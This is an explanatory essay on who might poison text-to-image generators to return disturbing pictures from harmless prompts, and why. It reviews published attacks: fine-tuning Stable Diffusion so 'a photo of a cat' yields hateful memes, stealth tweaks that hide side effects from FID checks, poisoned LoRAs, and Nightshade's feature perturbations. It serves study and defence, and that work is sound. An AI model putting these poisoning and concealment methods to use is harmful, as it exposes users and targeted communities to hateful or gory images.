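# Who would poison image generators to produce disturbing pictures, and why

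## What poisoning an image generator means, and how to judge a possible attacker

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and many smaller products run on a model that another company built. Data poisoning means deliberately altering what a model learns from so that it behaves as the attacker wants. In model tampering, which is more direct, the attacker changes the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or trains it further on malicious examples, then distributes it as a normal model. People in the field often call both poisoning.

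The poisoning discussed here makes an image generator return disturbing content when an ordinary user types a benign prompt, such as "a photo of a cat". Disturbing content means a sexual, violent, hateful or frightening picture that the user did not ask for. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, made that same prompt return hateful memes. Whether anyone outside a laboratory has a reason and a way to do the same depends more on people than on models.

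### How words get attached to pictures

A model of this kind learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures. In rough outline, once Stable Diffusion is trained, a text encoder converts the prompt into a list of numbers. The program then starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, using those numbers to guide each step. A decoder converts the result into a visible image. To draw a cat, the model relies on a learned association between captions containing the word "cat" and certain shapes and textures, not on a definition of a cat.

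An attacker can exploit this with false pairs. If enough of the training pictures with "cat" in the caption show something else, the word begins to steer the noise toward that other thing. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out that how many is enough depends on the number of training pictures for the one concept under attack, which is far smaller than the billions a model may learn from in total.

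The targeted prompt is the one the attacker chooses to corrupt. Corruption can spread to other prompts, especially ones with a similar meaning, which may give the attack away. Some attackers instead tie the hidden behavior to a trigger, a word or phrase that switches it on in a tampered model. A rare trigger helps hide the attack, but it doesn't suit an attacker who wants strangers to see the picture, because they are unlikely to type it.

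Adding disturbing pictures to the training set does not by itself make a model produce them more often in response to harmless prompts. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on collections in which between 0% and 9.6% of the pictures were unsafe, and tested each version on 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 provocative ones. The overall share of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 26.4%, but on the harmless prompts it stayed at about 1%. Unsafe pictures with accurate captions apparently teach a model to draw such things on request. To corrupt the output for "a photo of a cat", an attacker also has to teach the model a false link between those words and disturbing pictures.

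That link has become harder to plant. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, surveyed 13 popular image models and found that every one since DALL-E 3 whose makers disclose their captioning method uses captions written by another AI system, a vision-language model. If an attacker posts a picture of a statue with the caption "cat", the captioning model replaces the caption with "statue". The attacker then has to alter the pixels, either to fool the captioner or to hide misleading features in a picture with a correct caption. Both methods are feasible, but they take more skill than writing a false caption. In the team's experiments, pictures that fooled the captioner corrupted the chosen prompts in 94% to 99% of cases.

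### The ways in

Scraped pictures are the easiest way for an attacker to reach training data, since many developers collect it from the public web. Publishers of large datasets often distribute lists of web addresses, and others download the pictures themselves. When a domain on the list lapses, whoever buys it can choose which pictures later downloaders receive. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for captions that suited an attack and whose pictures were hosted on domains that could be bought for a total of $1,000. Altering 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. That model matched pictures to words rather than generating pictures, so the experiment is better evidence about whether attackers can tamper with training data than about how tampering affects image generators.

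This attacker controls only a few pictures. Somebody else decides whether to collect them, how to caption them and when to train. *TraceGuard* (2026), a proposed filter for poisoned image-text data, assumes an attacker with the same limits, who can act only through the training data and cannot touch the training procedure or the finished model. Disturbing pictures face an extra obstacle because developers often screen for them, as the makers of Stable Diffusion 2 did for sexual content. The attacker also cannot target one victim, because poison that works affects everybody who uses the model.

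Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples, is a narrower target. Each example has more influence in a small set, but the attacker has to get examples into that set by supplying, selling or labeling data. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, describes how dishonest workers on labeling platforms could mix false labels with accurate ones. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) covers two less obvious routes for an attack, the captioning model and the human ratings that developers use to adjust a model's output.

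An attacker who shares a tampered model doesn't need to get into anyone's systems. Wu, Yu and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls the fine-tuning and either uploads the result to a model-sharing site or is a contractor hired by a company to do the training. Uploading is possible because of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter, and LoRAs, small add-on files that give an image model a new style or subject. According to *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), making a poisoned LoRA requires consumer-grade hardware and no access to public datasets. Users choose add-ons by preview pictures, ratings and download counts, and the sharing platforms check pictures and text but have no tools for inspecting weights. The number of LoRAs also makes a poisoned one easier to hide. By one count that Chen and colleagues cite, the sharing site Civitai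 trains 868,069 a month. The attacker cannot control whether anyone picks the file, or whether they combine it with models and add-ons the attacker never tested.

An insider avoids most of these difficulties. An employee or contractor may already have access to the training data, the code or the weights, and may know which checks exist. But few people have that access, so there would be few suspects. Hershkovitz distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who tend to do conspicuous damage, from insiders recruited by a rival, a criminal group or a foreign service to plant something subtle. Disturbing pictures look much more like the work of an insider with a grievance.

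### What poisoning is not

News stories and even some technical writing confuse poisoning with other things, most often with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get forbidden output from a model that nobody has tampered with. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), sorts attacks by the control they require. Data poisoning requires control over some of the training data and model poisoning requires control over the model itself, while a jailbreak requires only the ability to send the model prompts. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, separate them by where the malicious material enters, which is the training samples for poisoning and the user's input for jailbreaks. For judging motives, the more useful difference is that a jailbreaker wants the picture and asks for it, while a victim of poisoning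 gets it without doing either.

Accidents are harder to tell apart from poisoning because the two look the same to the user. *ART* (2024) describes an automated search for harmless-looking prompts that lead to violent, sexual or otherwise harmful pictures. The search succeeded in 56% to 63% of attempts on three popular open models, with no attacker involved. Because it was designed to find failures, the 1% that Friedrich and colleagues measured is probably a better guide to everyday use, though that figure depends on the model and on what the safety classifiers count as unsafe. At that rate, a million pictures would include ten thousand unsafe ones. One horrible picture from an innocent prompt is therefore very weak evidence of an attacker. A report of an attack needs something more, such as the same prompt repeatedly failing in the same way, or a file that somebody can examine.

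A model file can also contain malware, which is hostile code that attacks the computer when someone loads or uses the model. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports a scan of 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms between March and May 2026. The scan found 41 malicious models, all on the sharing site Hugging Face. One opened a remote connection that would let an outsider control the victim's machine, and people had downloaded it 108 times before the scan caught it. But the scan looked for harmful actions on the computer, and a model that only draws the wrong picture performs none, so the count of 41 is no evidence of how many poisoned image models are in circulation. Malware and poisoning also require different defenses. SafeTensors, a file format that holds only weights, prevents code from running, but it can still store corrupted weights.

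### Four settings and four questions

Motives and access vary so much between settings that a general answer to "who would do this?" isn't very useful. Four settings cover most of the plausible cases. The first is sabotage of a commercial service, where someone wants a company's image generator to embarrass it. The second is apps used by children, which need separate treatment because the harm is greater and the user is less able to understand what has happened. The third is open-weight models run at home, where people are exposed through the files they download from strangers. The fourth is activism, where the poisoner wants to make a point, perhaps about the use of artists' work without permission, and may be quite open about it.

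The same four questions apply in each setting. What would the attacker gain? Could they get in? Is there an easier substitute for poisoning, such as a jailbreak, malware or a faked screenshot? And what would happen to them if somebody found out?

Asking whether a substitute for poisoning would work probably rules out the most candidates. Someone who wants a gruesome picture to post can usually ask an image generator for one. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers turned news captions into unsafe prompts and had people judge 1,500 of the resulting images. In that test, 89.2% of the gore prompts and 47.6% of the sexually explicit ones produced harmful content. Poisoning has an advantage only when the attacker needs someone else to receive the picture after typing an innocent prompt. Even then, a faked example may be enough if the attacker's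 aim is to make the public believe this happened.

Suppose Dana sells greeting cards online, and a competitor's site lets customers design their own with an image generator. Dana would like that generator to answer "a birthday cake" with something gory. This would upset some of the competitor's customers and perhaps bring a week of bad press, but it would be hard to do. The competitor rents its model from a large company, so Dana cannot change the weights, and any pictures planted on the web would have to get through collection, filtering and captioning before a future version learned from them. That version would also serve thousands of businesses that Dana has no quarrel with. Faking a screenshot of a gory cake would take ten minutes and do much of the same damage. If the poisoning were discovered, a direct competitor would be an obvious suspect. The attack is still possible, but Dana has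 no reason to choose it. If Dana were instead the contractor who fine-tunes the competitor's model, access would no longer be a problem, but there would be little hope of staying anonymous.

### A starting list of suspects

Hershkovitz's memorandum lists actors to assess with these questions. It covers the poisoning of all kinds of AI systems from a national security perspective.

| Actor | Motives | Means |
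|---|---|---|
| States | Geopolitical advantage, disruption | Patient, deniable operations |
| State-aligned proxies | Profit, political alignment, deniability for the state | Technical skill, planting models in public collections |
| Insiders | Grievance, coercion, recruitment by outsiders | Direct access to training and labeling |
| Corporate competitors | Sabotage, harm to a rival's reputation | Manipulated datasets, corrupted outsourced components |
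| Criminal groups | Money, fraud | Poisoned fraud-detection models, poisoning for hire |
| Supply-chain actors | Exploiting distribution channels, or none (unwitting spread) | Poisoned models, plugins or model collections |
| Hacktivists | Protest, political messages, protection of their own work | Visible manipulation, self-poisoning tools such as Nightshade |
| Low-resource actors | Curiosity, opportunism, activism | Cheap manipulation of open data |

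The table lists possible attackers, and an actor's inclusion is not evidence that it has ever attacked. Hershkovitz writes that attacks on the training stages of deployed language models "remain largely theoretical". The memorandum also refers to real incidents, but each must be checked against the stricter standard of a documented case, which requires a named or described attacker, a real target outside research, and evidence of how the attack worked.

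Few of the motives call for a disturbing picture. A fraud ring wants a bank's model to miss a transaction without anyone noticing, and a state trying to distort an adversary's intelligence over several years would be foolish to reveal itself with gore. People who use disturbing pictures want a victim or an audience to notice, so they are more likely to be aggrieved insiders, hacktivists, the occasional competitor, or the hobbyists and lone actors in the bottom row, which presumably includes internet trolls. The table should also have a row for people who want to harm children, because they are among the first suspects a parent would think of when an image generator is used in a classroom or a drawing app.

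## The laboratory case: hateful memes from "a photo of a cat"

People who want to insult a religious or ethnic group can use a picture that its victim is sure to notice. Wu and colleagues built their experiment around such an attacker. They posted the paper in October 2023 and presented it at USENIX Security, a major academic conference on computer security, in August 2025. Twenty example pictures were enough to make a harmless prompt return a hateful meme, but the attack is easy only for someone who already controls the model's training.

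### The attacker and the victims

Training an image model from scratch is expensive, so companies download finished models or pay contractors to adapt them. In the paper, the attacker is the person who uploads the model or the contractor who adapts it. Wu and colleagues cite a precedent, a doctored language model on Hugging Face that a security company made as a demonstration.

This attacker wants the targeted prompt to return the hateful picture and every other prompt to work normally. The second aim matters because a company that notices something wrong will not deploy the model, and then no user will see the picture.

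The paper names two main victims. One is the company, which loses its users' trust. The other is the community that the meme attacks. The attacker reaches its members by corrupting a prompt they are likely to type, so he doesn't need to know who they are or where to find them. One example in the paper pairs the prompt "a photo of a kippah" (the head covering that Jewish men traditionally wear) with the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature. The victims see the insult while doing something harmless with a tool they had no reason to distrust, and some might conclude that the company itself is antisemitic.

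This motive is believable, since people already spread these memes to hurt others, but the plan has weaknesses. Plenty of people who aren't Jewish would type "a photo of a kippah", such as a teacher preparing a slide, and many Jewish users never would. The attacker would probably not see anyone's reaction. Someone who wants to show antisemitic pictures to Jewish people can also post them under news stories or send them directly, which takes almost no effort and reaches an audience. Tampering with a model makes more sense for someone who wants the insult to seem to come from the machine, but probably only a small share of the people who post such memes want that.

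Hateful memes have one practical advantage over gore or nudity in that filters often miss them. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker classifies Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that has become a hate symbol in some circles, as safe. Wu and colleagues also cite a classifier that is over 90% accurate on unsafe pictures in general but only 44.19% accurate on hateful memes. Much of what makes the cartoon frog hateful is its history, which the image itself doesn't show.

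The team used the prompts "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". To limit misuse, they did not test the kippah prompt or any other pairing of a meme with the people it targets.

### Twenty pictures

The team mainly used Stable Diffusion v2, an open-weight model, and four memes: Pepe the Frog, the Happy Merchant, Porky and Sheeeit. For each meme, they took close variants from an archive of posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and paired them with the caption "a photo of a cat". They fine-tuned the model on 5, 10, 20 or 50 of these pairs, then generated 100 pictures using the same caption as the prompt.

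The researchers measured success with BLIP, a separate model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, giving similar pictures similar lists. They compared the list for each generated picture with the list for the original meme using cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction. They then averaged the results over the 100 pictures. A higher score means that the "cats" look more like the meme.

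With five examples, the score for the Happy Merchant was 77.31%, and it could reach 81.34% with more. Pepe the Frog was harder to reproduce, scoring 52.85% with five examples. The researchers report that 20 examples produced a close resemblance for all four memes. They suspect that the model learns some visual features more easily than others, but they did not investigate why the memes differed.

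The pictures changed gradually as the number of examples rose. With five pictures of Pepe, the model still drew realistic cats and some cartoon-style cats. With 50, the ears and whiskers had almost disappeared and the frog's red lips dominated. The extra examples brought smaller and smaller gains in similarity.

The percentages should be read carefully, because the paper sets no score above which an attack counts as a success. Ordinary pictures of cats and trucks from the untouched model score about 60% against each other, perhaps because both look like photographs. Trucks drawn by the model that had learned Pepe as a cat scored 42% against the frog, and those may well have been normal trucks. So a score around 80% probably means a strong resemblance, and one around 40% may mean none. Scores in the 60s are harder to interpret, and Pepe was still at 66% with 20 examples.

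### How the damage spreads

The attack worked on the targeted cat prompt, but the model also drew the Happy Merchant caricature when the researchers asked for a dog, an airplane or a truck. They call this a side effect. The table gives the similarity to each meme for four prompts, after fine-tuning on 20 examples with the cat caption. The figure for the Happy Merchant is slightly higher than the 81.34% the researchers report elsewhere.

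| Meme | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Airplane" | "Truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Merchant | 82% | 82% | 72% | 55% |
| Porky | 74% | 72% | 51% | 45% |
| Sheeeit | 73% | 65% | 42% | 39% |
| Pepe the Frog | 66% | 59% | 47% | 42% |

In every row the score falls from left to right. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how closely the model's pictures of each subject resemble its pictures of the target. To measure this, they had the untouched model generate 100 pictures of each subject and compared them pair by pair. Dogs were the most similar to cats and trucks the least, so the side effects were strongest for the subjects most like the target. The same pattern appeared when the team made "dog" the targeted prompt.

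The evidence is strong for dogs but weaker for airplanes and trucks, because the only sample pictures that show airplanes or trucks turning into the meme come from the Happy Merchant model. For the other three memes, the truck scores are low enough that the truck pictures may have been normal.

Four subjects are also too few to establish a correlation with much confidence, but a further experiment supports the explanation. Adding clean examples of a similar concept to the fine-tuning reduced the spread, and it also helped with airplanes and trucks. Clean examples of an unrelated subject, cartoon cars, did not help, and dogs from that model still scored 80.16% against the Happy Merchant. This suggests that adding clean pictures of just any subject is not enough to stop the spread.

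Other researchers have run into the same problem. In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), a team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on pictures of one class of object, with a visual mark added to the pictures, and the mark also appeared in pictures of other classes. *REDEditing* (2025), which presents another method for making a model produce toxic images, criticizes earlier methods because they damage harmless pictures, which makes the attack harder to hide.

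A company could look for this kind of damage without knowing which prompt to try. A common measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares two sets of pictures. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the FID combines the distance between the two sets' averages with the difference in how their numbers vary. A lower score is better, and two sets with the same averages and variation score zero. Wu and colleagues took 2,000 captions from a standard collection of everyday photographs, generated one picture for each, and compared the results with the real photographs.

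The clean model scored 40.4. The basic attack, with 20 examples of the Happy Merchant, raised the score to 91.9, which is much worse. The stealthier version, which mixed in clean examples of a similar concept, raised it only to 49.4.

But 91.9 is the worst of the four cases. The other memes raised the score only to between 44.4 and 46.7, which a busy company might not notice, and the stealthier version lowered them to between 40.4 and 42.6. The Porky model scored only 46.3, yet its dogs resembled the meme almost as much as its cats did, so typing "a photo of a dog" would have been a better test. FID summarizes all 2,000 pictures at once, including kitchens and street scenes, so damage that mostly affects animals can have little effect on the score.

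The stealthier attack is also less clean than the lower FID suggests. For the Happy Merchant, it reduced the dogs' similarity to the meme by an average of 10.92 points, but it also reduced the cats' similarity by 5.39 points. Dogs would still be at about 71%, roughly the same as airplanes after the basic attack, which the researchers counted as corrupted. The sample pictures in the paper show normal dogs, but with an average that high, many of the other dog pictures probably weren't normal.

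The attacker can also reduce the side effects by choosing a prompt that already describes the meme. With five examples, Pepe the Frog scored 84.86% when the targeted prompt was "a photo of a cartoon frog", against 49.32% when it was "a photo of a dog". A matching prompt therefore needs fewer examples, and fewer examples do less damage to the rest of the model. But Wu and colleagues point out that the attacker then can't choose the prompt freely. For someone who wants to reach a particular community, that freedom is most of the attack's value, because a prompt like "a photo of a cartoon frog" doesn't single out an obvious group to persecute.

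### Other wordings, other pictures, later training

The corruption persisted when the team reworded the prompts. When they asked for "an image" or "a picture" of a cat instead of "a photo", the images' similarity to the Happy Merchant stayed between 80% and 82%. Adding an adjective such as "popular" or "political" to the cartoon frog prompt changed the score by about a point.

The researchers also tampered with the model so that "a photo of a cat" returned naked women while "a photo of a dog" still returned dogs. The paper gives a few sample pictures and no score, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. The result is still relevant to disturbing content in general, because the developers' filtering of sexual material did not protect against somebody who trained the model further afterward.

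Versions 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion scored similarly for the Happy Merchant, at 82.37%, 80.93% and 79.70%. All three belong to the same family and were already old by the time of the conference.

A company that adopts a model may fine-tune it again for its own purposes, which could accidentally remove the corruption. To test this, Wu and colleagues took a model poisoned to produce the Happy Merchant meme from the prompt "a photo of a cat" and fine-tuned it on 10 pictures of the red race car from the film *Cars*. The model learned to draw the car, but the images it produced from the cat prompt still had over 75% similarity to the meme. The test used one meme and only 10 unrelated pictures, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a company retrained a model on thousands of varied pictures.

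*The Alignment Illusion* reports a different outcome for the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, which was poisoned so that prompts about a joker produced Donald Trump. Further training with a reward for pictures that people would prefer progressively weakened the corruption. But that training used joker prompts, so it repeatedly corrected the association that the attack had planted, whereas the other model was trained on pictures of a race car, which did not correct how it drew cats. Later training is probably a good remedy when it happens to include the corrupted prompt and an unreliable one otherwise.

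Training of this kind, based on human ratings, has also become common. *The Alignment Illusion* surveys 14 image models, and every one with a public technical report since August 2025 had gone through it. This helps against poison that enters at an earlier stage of a developer's own training, but not against a dishonest contractor who alters the finished model afterward.

*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how further fine-tuning affects a different attack that uses triggers. The fine-tuning gradually weakened the corruption, but training through a LoRA weakened it less than retraining the whole model.

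### What a company could do

Most of the defenses that Wu and colleagues propose apply after the model has generated an image. A company could use a vision-language model to compare each output with known hateful memes, or train a classifier to recognize them. Either check would need regular updates because new hate symbols keep appearing. They also advise companies to collect user complaints and, once they know which prompt is corrupted, to fine-tune the model on that prompt with correct images.

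These measures are sensible, and the paper presents them as effective ways to mitigate the risk, but it doesn't test any of them. The last one also starts with a complaint, so someone has to receive the hateful picture first.

Output filters vary widely in how well they work. In another part of *The Alignment Illusion*, the researchers corrupted the ratings used in training so that prompts about a traffic accident produced pictures with blood. Of 256 pictures from the corrupted models, 159 contained blood. A filter called Q16 blocked 149 of those, while Stable Diffusion's own safety checker blocked eight. Q16 also blocked 43 pictures with no blood in them, so it rejected three-quarters of all the pictures. A company running a children's app might accept that, but one running a general service probably wouldn't. These results also don't show that either filter would recognize a hateful meme.

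Checking the model before adopting it is harder, because the person checking doesn't know which prompt to test. Researchers have built detectors for models with hidden triggers, but Wang and colleagues tried two of them, in two variants each, against their attack. The scores ranged from 8% to 66% on a measure that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms.

### How easy it really is

In the basic version of this attack, the 20 poisoned examples were the entire fine-tuning set, with no genuine pictures to dilute them and nobody else inspecting them. Most discussions of poisoning concern training sets with millions or billions of pictures. If someone planted 20 mislabeled memes on the web, a developer would mix them with a huge number of genuine cat pictures. Nightshade, by Shan and colleagues, assumes an outsider and is a better guide to how many pictures such an attacker would need.

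*The Alignment Illusion* makes the related objection that screening is likely to catch pictures that plainly don't match their captions. This is a serious obstacle for the outsider but doesn't affect the attacker in Wu and colleagues' scenario, who runs the training and has no reason to screen out their own poisoned pictures.

The technical part is easy for that attacker, because a determined hobbyist could get the necessary pictures and computing time. An extended version of the paper reports that the attack remained fairly effective in some cases with only a quarter of the usual training passes.

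Getting a company to use the tampered model is the difficult part, and the experiment did not test it. The team controlled the model from the start and stopped after examining its pictures, so they did not learn whether a company would choose such a model from a sharing site or whether its ordinary checks would find the problem. A company that sells pet portraits would soon notice a corrupted "cat", so the attacker needs a prompt that the company won't try but the intended victims will. "A photo of a kippah" might meet both conditions, which makes it a better choice in practice than "a photo of a cat". The team did not measure whether its side effects would reach more common prompts such as "a photo of a hat", which could still give the attack away.

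The prompts were also very simple. The extended version notes that each one contained a single concept, whereas people often type several ("a cat asleep on a red sofa, watercolor"). Adding an adjective did not weaken the attack, but that is a much smaller change than adding a sofa and an art style. No people judged the pictures, which the paper lists as a limitation. Software measured how similar they were to the memes, but that doesn't show whether members of the targeted community would recognize the memes or feel hurt by them.

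Wang and colleagues fill some of these gaps by having people judge samples of the pictures, using longer prompts with actions and settings, and testing newer models. The judges found the attacker's chosen subject in 98.8% of the sampled pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 96.6% from SDXL and 94.7% from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Ordinary prompts still gave the right picture more than 96% of the time.

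Those numbers are better than anything in the earlier paper, but the attack works only when the prompt contains a rare trigger word. In one example, sunglasses become a sandwich only when the trigger is present. This reliance on a trigger probably explains much of why the side effects are so small. The results are good evidence that someone can tamper with newer models and long prompts, but much weaker evidence that someone can do it without being noticed using everyday words.

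Corrupting many prompts at once is harder still. Wang and colleagues found that most older methods got worse as the number of corrupted concepts grew. With one method, the share of ordinary prompts that produced the right picture fell from 75.0% to 58.3% as the number of concepts rose from 50 to 500. Their own method, which again used triggers, avoided most of this decline. Wu and colleagues corrupted one prompt per model, which suits an attacker targeting one community but not someone who wants to ruin a whole service.

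*Tuning Just Enough* (2026) points out that newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use several text encoders, and that attacks on these designs remain largely unexplored. An attack that corrupts a single encoder may not work on them. But Wang and colleagues' result on Stable Diffusion 3.5 suggests that the newer design offers little protection against someone who can retrain the model. An attacker may not even need to replace the whole model, since *Customization under Fire* describes tests of poisoned add-ons on popular shared models.

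None of these later papers repeats the original experiment, in which an everyday prompt produced hateful memes, on a current model. The closest is the traffic accident test in *The Alignment Illusion*, which paired a natural phrase with a disturbing result. But blood in a picture of an accident is far less surprising than an antisemitic caricature in place of a cat, and the model already tended to produce such images.

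Wu and colleagues believe that their attack would also work on closed models such as OpenAI's DALL-E series, whose weights outsiders cannot download. They could not test this, but they argue that closed models also turn the prompt into numbers that guide the picture. This is reasonable, since a closed model fine-tuned on memes labeled as cats would probably learn to draw memes when asked for cats. But a customer who can only send prompts to the model cannot fine-tune it, so for closed models the result is mainly a warning about employees and contractors who can already change the weights.

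## Artists who poison their own pictures: Nightshade

Outside the laboratory, the best-known people who try to poison image generators are artists, and they do it openly. Their main tool is Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago. Shawn Shan, then a doctoral student there, built it with a team that includes Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng. They posted the paper in October 2023 and released the program in January 2024. An artist runs a picture through Nightshade before putting it online. The picture looks almost the same, but a model that trains on it learns something false. In the team's examples, a request for a dog returns a cat and a request for a car returns a cow, which are useless to the customer but not disturbing.

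### What the artists want

Companies trained image models on artists' work without asking, and some of those models can imitate an artist whose name appears in the prompt. Artists who object can sue, but lawsuits take years. They can also join opt-out lists or put instructions to scrapers in a file called robots.txt, but Shan and colleagues point out that compliance is voluntary, that smaller AI companies have no incentive to comply, and that nobody can reliably detect violations.

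Karla Ortiz and two other artists sued Midjourney, Stability AI and two other companies in January 2023. A few months earlier, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, she had suggested a tool that would make image generators produce pictures of bananas whenever someone used her name as a prompt.

Nightshade's makers describe its purpose in terms of money. In a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), they say the goal is "not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive. If it costs enough, a company may prefer to pay artists for a license. They say in the same statement, which also appears in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), that Nightshade puts "a small incremental price" on each item taken without permission. On the University of Chicago podcast *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy*, Zhao said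 that Nightshade was meant to give "a little bit of teeth to copyright".

The team had already released Glaze, which protects an artist's style from someone who fine-tunes a private copy of a model on 10 or 20 of that artist's pictures. Nightshade instead targets the base model that a company trains for everybody, and the paper reports that enough poison can stop such a model from drawing anything recognizable. The team hopes never to break a model, but its plan works only if developers believe that artists could break one.

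Access is easy for this group. Artists don't need to buy their way into a dataset, because the scrapers come to them.

### How a picture of a dog teaches a model to draw a cat

Before a model such as Stable Diffusion learns from a picture, its encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. Two pictures that look identical to a person can have quite different features, and Nightshade exploits this. It starts with an ordinary photo of a dog and a picture of a cat. Then it searches for a small change to the dog photo's pixels that brings the photo's features as close as possible to the cat's, with a penalty if the change becomes too visible. A person who checks the result sees a dog with a correct caption, but the model receives the word "dog" with a cat's features.

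This also works when developers use AI-written captions, as most now do, because a captioning model usually describes the poisoned photo as showing a dog too. When the team replaced every caption with one written by BLIP, an image-captioning model, the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%. The team did not test the more capable captioning models that developers have adopted since.

The attack needs few poisoned pictures because they compete only with the clean pictures of one concept and its close relatives. Shan and colleagues call the scarcity of those clean pictures concept sparsity, and measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of about 600 million captioned pictures. The word "dog" appears in the captions of about 0.1% of them and "fantasy" in 0.04%. More than 92% of the nouns in the collection each appear with less than 0.04% of the pictures, or fewer than 240,000.

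Poisoned pictures also influence the model more than clean ones do. Real dog photos vary in breed, pose, background and caption, so their effects on the model partly cancel out. Nightshade uses typical cats and captions that focus on the dog, so that every poisoned picture changes the model in the same direction.

### What the experiments found

Shan and colleagues first tried a crude attack, giving pictures false captions. They trained a small model from scratch on one million captioned pictures and attacked 121 concepts, one at a time. With 500 false pairs, human judges found that the model failed on the targeted concept 82% of the time. With 1,000, it failed 98% of the time. But a standard check of whether captions match their pictures caught 89% of the false pairs, so a careful developer would probably discard most of them. The same check caught only 47% of Nightshade's pictures, and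 the ones it missed were still enough for the attack to work.

For the main experiments, the team took three finished models (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) and updated each with 100,000 new captioned pictures plus the poisoned ones. They then generated 1,000 pictures for each targeted prompt and used an image classifier to identify each one's subject. They also recruited 185 people to rate samples. Fifty poisoned pictures produced a success rate of 70% to 80%. The paper's headline claim is that fewer than 100 can completely control a prompt in SDXL, but its detailed results are slightly weaker, with 85% success at 100 pictures and 96% at 200.

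"Success" here means that the classifier identified something other than the thing requested, not necessarily the cat. The sample pictures do show cats and cows with more than about 100 poisoned pictures, but the percentages also count any other wrong subject. The difference doesn't matter to an artist who just wants the model to fail, but the figures probably overstate how well the attack would work for somebody who wanted one particular horrible picture to appear.

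The damage also spread to related words. The team measured how far apart words are in the model's representation of text and tested about 2,000 concepts on SDXL.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts tested | Failure with 100 poisoned pictures | With 200 | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
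| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The clean models failed on up to 8% of pictures in the main tests, so the bottom row probably shows no damage. Prompts using words closer to "dog", such as "puppy" and "husky", also produced wrong pictures. This spread would be a problem for an attacker who hopes to stay hidden, as it was with Wu and colleagues' hateful memes. It is useful to artists, though, because a company can't repair the damage by quietly changing "dog" to "big puppy" in its customers' prompts. The damage can also reach more loosely related prompts, such as those naming the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, which went wrong after the team poisoned "fantasy art".

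The figure of 100 pictures depends on how much clean data is added along with the poison. If 0.1% of captions mention a dog, an update of 100,000 pictures contains only about 100 clean dog pictures, roughly as many as the poisoned ones. When the team trained models from scratch, the amount of poison they needed grew in proportion to the clean data and averaged 2% of the pictures related to the concept. LAION-Aesthetic has about 600,000 pictures with "dog" in the caption, and 2% of that is 12,000. A few thousand artists working together could post that many, but they would have to agree on the word, and most of what they posted would have to end up in the training set.

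Artists who don't coordinate might still damage a model as a whole. When the team poisoned 250 unrelated concepts in SDXL with 100 pictures each, the model's output got worse even for prompts that nobody had targeted. Its FID, a measure of picture quality in which lower is better, rose from 15.0 to 39.6. A program that produces random noise scores 49.4. But the test used 25,000 poisoned pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones, a far higher proportion of poisoned pictures than any real scrape of the web is likely to contain.

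Some other results look more worrying for developers. Poison designed on one model still worked at least 72% of the time on a different one. It also worked on longer prompts, such as "a dog in the Amazon rainforest". A model trained on 500 poisoned pictures still failed 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

### Why a cat and not a horror

The method seems to allow a disturbing picture in place of the cat, although the team never tested one. Why, then, would an angry artist use only harmless pictures?

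Artists who want to make scraping expensive may have reason to make the model produce disturbing pictures instead of merely wrong ones, because the same number of poisoned pictures would cost the company much more. A customer who asks for a dog and gets a cat will assume that the model is bad at dogs, and may just try again. If the picture shows a mutilated body, the customer will take a screenshot, the story could be in the news by evening, and the company might have to withdraw the model that day.

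That would matter most to an activist who cared only about the size of the company's loss. The artists mostly want to be asked for permission and paid, and disturbing content would make both less likely. A developer can fix useless output by licensing clean pictures, but if its product has shown gore to strangers, it can call the police and present itself to the public as the victim. Artists would then quickly lose the considerable public sympathy they currently have.

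The harm would also fall on the wrong people. Artists who use Nightshade can't choose who sees the results, so a disturbing picture meant for a large AI company would reach a child making a birthday card or another illustrator looking for a reference. In the announcement of a September 2026 IEEE talk, *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI*, Zhao describes the lab's work as protecting the people most vulnerable to harm from generative AI, an aim that would be hard to reconcile with frightening strangers.

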